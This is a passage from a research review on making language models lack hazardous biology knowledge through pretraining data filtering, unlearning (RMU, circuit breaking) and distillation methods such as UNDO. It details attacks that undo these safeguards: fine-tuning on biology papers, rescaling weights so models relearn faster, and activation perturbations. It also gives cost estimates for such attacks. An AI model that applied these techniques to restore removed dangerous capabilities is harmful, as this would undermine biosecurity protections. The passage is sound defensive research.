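| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | +2.39 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +2.47 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

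Filtering out medicine hardly affects general knowledge, but it does damage biology. With both filters and at every size, biology suffers between about a quarter and a third as much damage as medicine. Token filtering removes about twice as much of both medicine and biology as document filtering does, so at these settings it looks more like a stronger filter than a more precise one. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine might damage biology even more. But a developer who switches to token filtering shouldn't expect biology to be unaffected.

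Some of this loss is unavoidable. Medical texts contain a good deal of biology, so an oracle model trained without any medicine would know less biology too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar pattern when biology is the target. A weak filter removed only biology, and a strict one also removed neighbouring fields such as medicine and chemistry. The strict filter left the model knowing less biology, because documents from those fields also contain some, but the model also lost knowledge of the fields themselves. Even the weak filter made the model worse at them. Both filters slightly improved the model on the rest of the corpus, because it spent more of its training there. This may also explain why some general scores rise a little after filtering.

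### What can a model work out from the rest?

Even a perfect filter can't remove what a model can infer from the remaining text. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games in which nobody is ever in check, then showed them positions from other games at the moment of the first check. The filtered models had learned enough about good moves to rank the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

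The filtered models were worse at the rule that a player must get out of check. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions. The same two moves are possible in both positions, but one is legal only in the first and the other only in the second. The largest filtered model preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with at least 93% for models trained on ordinary games.

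Marosi and Antal also give a formula for what happens when a filter misses some examples. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that remain in training. For models that are equally good at everything else,

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where odds(1) are the odds of a correct answer from a model trained on all the examples, and odds(0) are the odds from a model trained on none. Suppose the first model is right 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1, and the second is right half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the filter leaves 3% of the examples in, the odds are 0.03 × 99 + 0.97 × 1 = 3.94, and the model is right about 80% of the time. A few missed examples can therefore undo much of a filter's effect. The formula predicted the results well for escaping check and for naming the capitals of countries, but other skills needed extra fitted parameters.

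In a more realistic test, they filtered out 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the rest. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. The short Rust functions it wrote compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Some of its ability with Rust must have come from the remaining 3% of Rust documents, and some probably came from other programming languages.

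How far this applies to virology depends on the kind of knowledge. A model can infer general principles from ordinary biology, but it can hardly infer which mutation appeared in a particular experiment. Filtering should therefore work better against specific facts than against reasoning skills that many subjects share.

### Information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge, although they point out that a person could do the same search without a model.

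O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, works on activations, made filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. The two methods complement each other, since filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use that knowledge when somebody supplies it. None of the models resisted when they were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

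A filtered model's ability to use such information may even help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of dual-use research for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers, and withhold the database from everyone else.

### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions rather than answer them with nonsense. Earlier research on toxic language suggested that filtering could make this harder, since models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes worse at recognising and refusing it. To test whether the same is true of medicine, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried them on new examples of both.

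The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests hardly any more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy after token filtering because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is different because it consists mostly of words the model has also seen in harmless text.

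Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for the opposite approach. They trained models on dangerous biology but put a marker before the dangerous sentences. They then taught the models to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was not. A model with 14 billion parameters refused about 88% of the WMDP-Bio questions in open-ended form and 30% of ordinary virology questions. With plain refusal training, it refused 95% of the WMDP-Bio questions and 48% of the virology questions. When they varied how many of the dangerous answers in the training data were correct, models with more knowledge of the subject were better at refusing only the dangerous questions.

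This method is no use for open-weight models, because the knowledge is still in the weights, and Lee, Han and Yun assume that the company controls access. They also didn't test filtered models. But their result fits with Rathi and Radford's if the difficulty of refusing depends on which questions the model has to refuse. A model trained without any medical text can refuse all medical questions, but to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous while answering questions about vaccines, it has to distinguish two kinds of virology. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

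## Do filtered models resist fine-tuning better than unlearned ones?

In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, a model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than a model that had never known it. If the same is true of biology, a model trained on filtered data should need more fine-tuning to learn it than a model that learned it and then went through unlearning. Two studies have compared such models directly, and both support this, but their estimates of filtering's advantage range from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute whether such figures measure the effect of filtering at all.

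### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with two unlearned versions of the unfiltered model. The first used circuit breaking, which an earlier comparison had found to be the most tamper-resistant method. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added weights so that the model's activations on target text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on other text stay the same. The second added *latent adversarial training* to circuit breaking. In this training, an algorithm disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted answers while the model learns to withhold them.

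O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the papers in the biology forget set, going through them twice. Each of the four runs took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two processors. They measured resistance with two versions of WMDP-Bio, one without the guessable questions and one in which the model rates each answer separately. A model resisted if its scores stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The filtered models' scores rose during fine-tuning but were still well below that level at the end. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so they put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold.

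Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. General encyclopedia articles can hardly teach expert virology, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge in their weights. This is the study's clearest evidence that the two approaches differ in kind. It also means that a company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own office documents could undo the safeguard by accident.

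The filtered models were less resistant to attacks that disturb the activations instead of changing the weights. These attacks raised their multiple-choice scores a good deal, but not their scores when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks made the models better at guessing.

The 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the models' training tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be scarcer than compute. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and estimate that a suitable fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands. However, an attacker wouldn't need to pay for test questions, and nobody has measured how data quality affects the speed of relearning. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that a better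 attack might succeed where theirs failed.

Filtering's advantage seems to be limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on data without toxic or harmful text. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for virology because an answer requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant.

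### How large is the advantage over RMU?

Rathi and Radford measured resistance differently in their experiments on medicine. They fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it reached *parity*, the point at which it predicted other PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate at which it reached parity in the fewest steps.

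They report that token filtering is up to ten times as robust as RMU. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an RMU-treated model to reach parity. The ratio was 3 with loss masking and only 1.5 with document filtering. A developer who filters whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, therefore gets a small advantage over RMU by this measure.

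The RMU-treated model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved more gradually. Larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. This share fell most steeply for RMU, so the gap between filtering and unlearning widened with model size.

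Fine-tuning often reverses RMU quickly in large models too. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP biology and computer security questions after a modest amount of fine-tuning. With a newer variant of RMU, it regained 30. Some other unlearned models in the study regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities, which can make a model look very resistant if researchers measure only how much accuracy it regains on these questions.

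### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A developer who filters a corpus could use the target documents it collects as examples of what the model should not learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the models often did better at biology than models trained with filtering alone, perhaps because the false papers had taught them its vocabulary.

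Glarou and Jaggi had more success by training directly against the removed documents. Their method, DETER, uses the same filtered corpus as their document-filtering baseline, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it adds one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model, but DETER continues ordinary pretraining between these steps, which can repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute.

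They trained models of four sizes and fine-tuned each on PubMed until it reached parity. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three runs. The figure in brackets is that number divided by the number for document filtering alone.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 (1.3) | 0.17 (1.3) | 0.39 (3.1) |
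| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.5) | 0.17 (1.4) | 0.47 (4.1) |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.5) | 0.16 (1.4) | 1.58 (13.5) |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.15 (1.5) | 2.09 (20.4) |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already trained on filtered data, so their experiment shows how much RMU adds to a filter. It adds about 40%, and this hardly changes with size. They didn't test RMU without filtering, so they can't show which method is better alone, and RMU's apparent advantage here doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that document filtering beats RMU. The experiment does show that the same medical documents are far more useful during pretraining than afterwards, since Glarou and Jaggi used as many tokens of them for RMU as DETER had used.

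DETER also did fairly little damage to performance on other subjects. The next table shows how much RMU and DETER raised the loss on correct exam answers, compared with no filtering.

| Parameters | RMU: medicine | RMU: biology | RMU: general | DETER: medicine | DETER: biology | DETER: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +3.54 | +0.96 | +0.18 | +3.94 | +1.01 | +0.10 |
| 224 million | +3.61 | +0.78 | −0.03 | +4.19 | +0.73 | −0.05 |
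| 521 million | +5.10 | +1.01 | +0.14 | +4.79 | +0.70 | +0.17 |
| 1,030 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

At the largest size, DETER raised the loss on biology by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.01 for token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression steps and a stricter token filter at this size, so the last row isn't fully comparable with the others.

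DETER's optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps one set of running averages of past gradients for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used a single set for both in their smallest model, suppression looked far stronger, raising the loss on medical text by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But nearly all of this extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was no more resistant than the one with separate averages. It had also become useless at biology. A model's performance on the target knowledge before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long recovery will take.

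In the 521-million-parameter model, waiting until 60% of pretraining to start suppression raised the ratio to document filtering from 13.5 to 16.0, but it also did more damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model needs some training before its medical knowledge becomes distinct enough to suppress separately, and that larger models reach that point earlier. At the smallest model size, they also tried six alternatives to gradient ascent, including one that aims at equal probabilities for all tokens, but none balanced resistance and general loss better.

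The results are promising, but every model, including those trained with DETER, reached parity quickly. At the largest size, the DETER model reached it after about 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 2.09 million tokens, which is only 0.01% of its pretraining tokens. DETER's advantage over token filtering is also less certain than it appears in the first table. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest sizes well past parity, models trained with DETER and with token filtering did about equally well on medical exam questions. They pretrained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

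### Why do the token counts differ so much?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 305 million tokens, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up after 0.10 million. The studies set up their tests differently, as the table shows.

| Study | Largest model | Fine-tuning data | What counts as recovery | Result for filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology papers | WMDP-Bio score of the unfiltered model | Not reached after 305 million tokens |
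| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | PubMed articles | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed articles | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 0.10 million tokens with a document filter |
| Rosati and colleagues | 6.9 billion | WMDP-Bio questions | 60% accuracy on the training questions | 150 updates, or 125 after rescaling |

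Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model started with a loss on PubMed only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it typically gave the correct token about four-fifths as much probability. Two or three steps of fine-tuning removed this difference. From so little text, a model can learn what a journal abstract looks like, which phrases are common and how authors report statistics, but not much medicine. The unfiltered model had no such practice, because Glarou and Jaggi measured its loss before any fine-tuning on PubMed.

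The exam results support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million parameters had a loss on medical exam answers 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. By the time it predicted PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model, the gap was 1.54, so it was no better at answering medical questions than before. For the filtered model that had also gone through RMU, the gap fell from 5.35 to 1.63 over the same stage. A few steps of fine-tuning had removed almost everything that RMU added but left the filter's effect in place. Parity in PubMed loss therefore understates how well filtering resists the return of usable knowledge, and it may also understate filtering's advantage over unlearning.

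A filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning also depends on which knowledge was filtered out. The model can infer part of general medicine from the remaining text, so it has less to learn than for WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge of specific findings.

The models also differ in how much knowledge fine-tuning had to recover. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 21 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models. A small model with little training has less medical knowledge even without a filter, so a filtered one has less to learn to match it. However, large models tend to learn more from each token of fine-tuning, which makes it easier for them to catch up.

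Attack settings have a large effect too. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the learning rate that undid each safeguard fastest, and Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss after every step. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attack but report results at a single learning rate. The optimiser also matters, since the attack on Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model took 0.27 million tokens when they used one common optimiser for both training and attack, and 0.13 million when they used another.

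Some studies report how much accuracy the model regains instead of using a fixed threshold. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that this figure is hard to compare between models that start from different scores, since a model reduced to 25% has more to regain than one at 40%. The paper therefore compares models with nearly the same accuracy before the attack and tests them afterwards on questions held back from fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* counts an ability as recovered when the filtered model first matches the unfiltered model on that measure, within a limit of 1.31 billion tokens of the excluded viral sequences.

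Token counts from different studies aren't directly comparable. In the two studies that tested filtered models against unlearned ones (O'Brien and colleagues; Rathi and Radford), the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for longer. The size of the advantage depends on the filter, the unlearning method and the definition of recovery.

### Can the form of the weights explain the result?

Rosati and colleagues show that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to acquire it, because what a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties of its weights. They therefore object to the usual argument for filtering, which relies on the assumption that the model will be slow.

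A product of two weights shows the difference. Suppose the output of a tiny model depends on two weights only through their product, q × k. The weights 2 and 3 give the same output as 12 and 0.5, so nobody could tell the two models apart by using them. Now suppose that a step of gradient descent tries to change the product. It changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so for a small learning rate η,

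change in the product ≈ −η × g × (q² + k²),

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The last factor is 13 for the first pair of weights and 144.25 for the second. The two models know exactly the same things, but one learns about 11 times as fast.

Large language models contain many weights that work in pairs like this. Anyone who has the weights can multiply one member of each pair by a constant and divide the other by it. This needs no training or data and leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it changes the course of later fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues use "information content" for how much a model reveals and "optimisation geometry" for how its weights respond to training. Filtering removes the information content but does not determine the optimisation geometry.

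They also prove that a model can have no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. Suppose the input x is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a × x. When a = 0, the output is always zero, which gives no information about the answer. One step of gradient descent with the right step size sets a to 1, and the model is then always correct. The input already contained everything the task needed, so the model only had to learn to use it. A language model that knows general biology could be in a similar position for some virology questions, though no single step could teach it the result of an experiment it has never read about.

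To test the argument on real models, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models on WMDP-Bio questions. Each run made one pass through 1,172 questions in 293 updates, and another 100 questions were kept for testing. They ran each condition three times, with the questions in a different order each time. In one condition they rescaled the filtered model to make it learn faster, and in another they rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly.

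| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling entirely removed the filtered model's disadvantage. The slowed unfiltered model took longer than either version of the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology that the filter removed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how the released weights are scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for scaling.

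The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures how fast a model memorises answers it has just seen. On the held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from about 15 points to 6. With only 100 test questions and three runs, the true remaining gap could be larger or smaller.

The reversal is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on slowing down the unfiltered model. An attacker has no reason to do this, and could undo it just as easily if a developer had done it. Rosati and colleagues themselves argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can reach. By that standard, the right comparison is between sped-up versions of the filtered and unfiltered models, but they didn't test a sped-up unfiltered model.

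Rosati and colleagues' experiment is also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and uses different data. A model fine-tuned on questions from WMDP-Bio learns the format of the test and perhaps its weak points, such as the tendency of the longest answer to be correct. Choosing the longest answer does about as well on the full test as the released filtered model did on the held-out questions. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fine-tuning on papers and leaving out the guessable questions. Rosati and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with rescaled weights, so it is unknown whether a rescaled filtered model would catch up within 305 million tokens. They used the simplest form of gradient descent and note that other optimisers need a separate analysis.

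The objection does undermine any guarantee based on step counts alone. A result such as resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning applies to one set of weights and one attack, and an easy change to the weights can alter the number. The finding about Wikipedia text is less affected, because rescaling can change how fast a model learns from a text but can't supply facts that are in neither the text nor the weights.

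Unlearned models are vulnerable to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics, then used unlearning to make it fail on two of them. The unlearned model recovered after 280 updates without rescaling and after 25 with it. They tried three learning rates for each version, and both recovered fastest at the highest, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

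In the same experiment, a version of BERT-Tiny without any training on the news topics learned the two target topics in about 75 updates, while the unlearned model took about 252 on average. This is a reason to doubt that a model which never learned a subject must be slower to learn it. But this version was also much worse at the two topics that the unlearned model had kept, so the comparison isn't a fair test of filtering. A fair test would take filtered and unlearned models of equal general ability, rescale each to the form that learns fastest, and fine-tune both on the same papers with a search over learning rates.

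## How does unlearning followed by distillation work, and how close does it come to retraining?

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student that was slow to relearn Korean was distilled from an oracle model. This is impractical because a developer who had an oracle could release it directly. Unlearn-then-distill instead uses the existing model after ordinary unlearning as the teacher, which takes less compute to produce.

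The developer first unlearns the target with a method such as GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, which produces a *suppressed model*. A new model of the same design, starting from random weights, is then trained to reproduce the suppressed model's next-token probabilities on pretraining text. This text needs no labels and can include the target material. In the language experiment, half of the text was Korean.

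At each position in the text, the student minimises the *forward KL divergence* from the teacher:

KL(T ‖ S) = sum over all tokens v of T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v)).

Here T(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v, and S(v) is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two probabilities are equal for every token. "Forward" means the teacher's probabilities weight the sum, so the student's loss is highest when it gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher. The formula doesn't use the token that actually comes next in the text.

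Suppose the text contains "7 × 8 = 56". In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from this line to predict 56. A student with a MaxEnt teacher is trained on the same line, but its target after the equals sign is a nearly equal probability for every token. The line therefore doesn't train the student to give the answer, even if the multiplication table is still in the teacher's weights.

Bruce Lee, the study's first author, gives a fuller explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). A network learns a structure that is useful for prediction and supports many abilities, and unlearning leaves most of it in place. A fresh student has to build its own structure from the teacher's outputs, and if those outputs never display the target ability, training does not push the student to build the part that supports it. Lee describes this account as speculative, and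 it assumes that the outputs are free of the target, although a teacher's predictions on harmless text can carry traces of it.

### How much depends on the teacher?

Lee and colleagues tried the procedure with all three unlearning methods on their small Korean and arithmetic models. They trained each student for as many steps as the original model, then fine-tuned it on the target for 500 steps at ten learning rates. In all six cases, the student relearned the target more slowly than the suppressed model it had learned from, and in some, almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

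Distillation removes most of the head start, but a student that matches a filtered model is still vulnerable to this attack. In an online discussion of the work, Lee and colleagues note that the filtered arithmetic model itself reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division when attacked this way.

The weakest student learned arithmetic from an RMU teacher. That teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher did, but it relearned faster than the students of teachers made with the other two methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well its teacher separates the abilities to keep from the ones to remove. Only one of the six teachers was poor, so they can't tell whether its leftover multiplication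 ability or the damage to its addition mattered more.

More aggressive unlearning doesn't solve this, because the student also copies the teacher's collateral loss. *DUET* (2026) describes a related method that trains an existing model, rather than a fresh one, to imitate a teacher. The teacher is normally a model prompted to behave as if it had unlearned the target. In one test, it was instead a model unlearned with gradient ascent. The student forgot little of the target and, like its teacher, lost much of its general knowledge. When the student copied this teacher only on the forget set, it forgot more but still did worse on every measure than with the usual teacher.

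### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining did in these experiments. To make the cost adjustable, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

perturbed weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise.

The noise is random numbers drawn the same way as a new model's starting weights. The *mixing coefficient* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and the *noise scale* β sets how large the noise is. In most experiments β was 0.1.

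| α | Share of each suppressed weight that remains | Random part, with β = 0.1 | What the student starts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | The suppressed model, with nothing to repair |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.06 × noise | A badly damaged copy |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1 × noise | Small random weights; with β = 1, an ordinary fresh student |

For example, if a suppressed weight is 0.50 and the random number is 0.20, α = 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The undamaged suppressed model then acts as the teacher. Distillation continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. At α = 0.6, distillation used text equal to about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic.

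To compare the results, Lee and colleagues define a robustness score:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned).

Each P is a model's performance on the target after the relearning attack. The score is 0 if UNDO resists relearning no better than unlearning alone and 1 if it resists as well as perfect data filtering. In a made-up example, the attack brings an unlearned model to 80% accuracy on multiplication, a filtered one to 50% and an UNDO model to 65%. The score is then (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5.

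The experiments tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds each. Higher values made the models more resistant but also lengthened the distillation. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the number of training steps, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement was meaningful only at α = 0.55 and above. A score of 0.5 took about 30% of the steps needed to train a filtered model. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the steps, and the developer had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

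The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in steps because each distillation step also runs the teacher. This saving also excludes the compute used to train the original model, which is reasonable for a developer who already has one.

The amount of noise mattered much less than α. At α = 0.1, standard noise helped somewhat, but at most other settings a β of 0.05 worked about as well as a β of 1. In limited tests, Lee and colleagues found that adding all the noise at once made distillation faster than adding the same amount in several rounds.

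With α = 0.6, UNDO also outperformed existing methods designed to resist relearning. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, steers training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Another, RepNoise, pushes the model's activations on target text towards random noise. Both worked well at first but lost much of their effect over 500 steps of fine-tuning. At every attack strength tested, UNDO struck a better balance between suppressing the target abilities and preserving the others.

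Some of UNDO's resistance to relearning could come from the scale of its weights. Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing what it knows, and UNDO shrinks every weight before distillation. The search over ten learning rates should offset much of this effect, and distillation changes the weights again. But Lee and colleagues didn't rescale the finished models to learn as fast as possible, so the resistance scores may be somewhat too high.

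### Is this cheap enough to be useful?

One commenter in Lee and colleagues' online discussion had hoped that 1% of the pretraining compute would give nearly perfect robustness, and called 30% for half the robustness of filtering "brutally expensive". The commenter also doubted that many developers would choose a middle setting of α. A company willing to use half the compute of retraining might prefer to run a full distillation, which is more robust and more familiar. A low setting of α could still be useful as a trial before a full distillation run, since it takes little compute.

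The same commenter had expected a full distillation to take about a tenth of the compute of pretraining. Lee and colleagues were also surprised that it took about as much compute as pretraining, and offer two possible reasons. They didn't adjust the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities and can affect how fast a student learns. They had also trained their original models for an unusually short time, which made the distillation look long by comparison. If the second reason is right, distilling a commercial model could take a much smaller fraction of its pretraining compute.

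Damaging only the weights that matter for the target might also take less compute. Lee and colleagues suggest that this should work best for narrow targets such as single facts, which researchers can sometimes trace to particular parts of a model. A broad ability probably involves many parts that other abilities also use. They expect robust unlearning to become practically impossible once a target is broad and entangled enough, but they have no estimate of where that threshold lies.

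Targeting edits has proved difficult even for facts. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested four ways of locating the weights or internal features behind a piece of knowledge before editing them. None gave a clear improvement over untargeted edits. One method deleted parts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that seemed to hold facts about film directors. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on related film facts also dropped. Editing with another method produced good resistance to relearning, but so did editing randomly chosen features in several models.

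Bruce Lee goes further in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where he suspects that no method will robustly remove an ability from a finished model of the current kind with little compute. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it. The amount required probably depends on the model's size, its training time and the ability. The experiments are consistent with this, but failures of existing methods and results from very small models can't rule out a better method.

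### What happened on a real pretrained model?

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. This was harder because they first had to produce a good teacher. With the standard forget and retain sets, models trained with methods other than RMU often learned to distinguish the sets by superficial differences, so the unlearning didn't carry over to the test questions. To fix this, they had a language model turn both sets into questions and answers in the same format, leaving subject as the main difference.

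They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Shrinking destroys no information, since dividing the weights by 0.75 would restore them. Any removal therefore has to happen during the distillation that follows, as the weights change.

UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant on biology and computer security, even against the strongest of several attacks that varied in data, format and learning rate. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods therefore offered a similar balance between resistance and retained ability, and UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on Korean and arithmetic.

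Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had used to train Gemma-2-2B. Distilling on so little text could not repair heavier damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After UNDO, it scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, no better than guessing, at α = 0.6. Without access to Google's pretraining corpus, Lee and colleagues used a mixture of educational web pages, Wikipedia and conversations written by other language models, which may have covered less of what Gemma knew.

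The MMLU scores support this explanation, but nobody has tested it by running the distillation for longer. If a commercial model needed the same share of its corpus as the small models did at α = 0.6, Gemma-2-2B would need 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times what Lee and colleagues used. The true share could be quite different, because their small language model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and Gemma-2-2B on nearly 1,000. It is unclear how such long training affects the damage needed or the time to repair it.

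### Can developers make a good enough teacher for a whole domain?

No larger experiment with a fresh student seems to have appeared by December 2026. The most relevant newer evidence about teachers comes from Proud and Fram at the AI company Reflection, who tested unlearning on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found no method that removed an ability selectively and also withstood attack. Their planned experiments include distillation from a filtered teacher.

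A teacher for distillation must almost completely stop showing the target ability while keeping everything else, but it doesn't have to withstand attack, because the student won't inherit its weights. Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B without harming its Python or Bash. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell gradually at first, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In three of five later runs with this approach, the model's Bash ability was damaged too much before its Perl ability fell to the intended level.

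Editing a single layer did less damage to the other languages. All five runs reached a point where that damage was within the limits, but the goal was only to halve the model's success on Perl. A student distilled from a teacher that still solves nearly half of the Perl problems would learn a good deal of Perl.

A teacher can also seem to have forgotten facts that it still knows. In another experiment, Proud and Fram used RMU to suppress geographical facts in Qwen models. With the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when Proud and Fram listed possible answers and asked the models whether each one was right, the true answer received the highest probability of "yes" every time. A student could learn the facts from these outputs if the distillation text included such questions.

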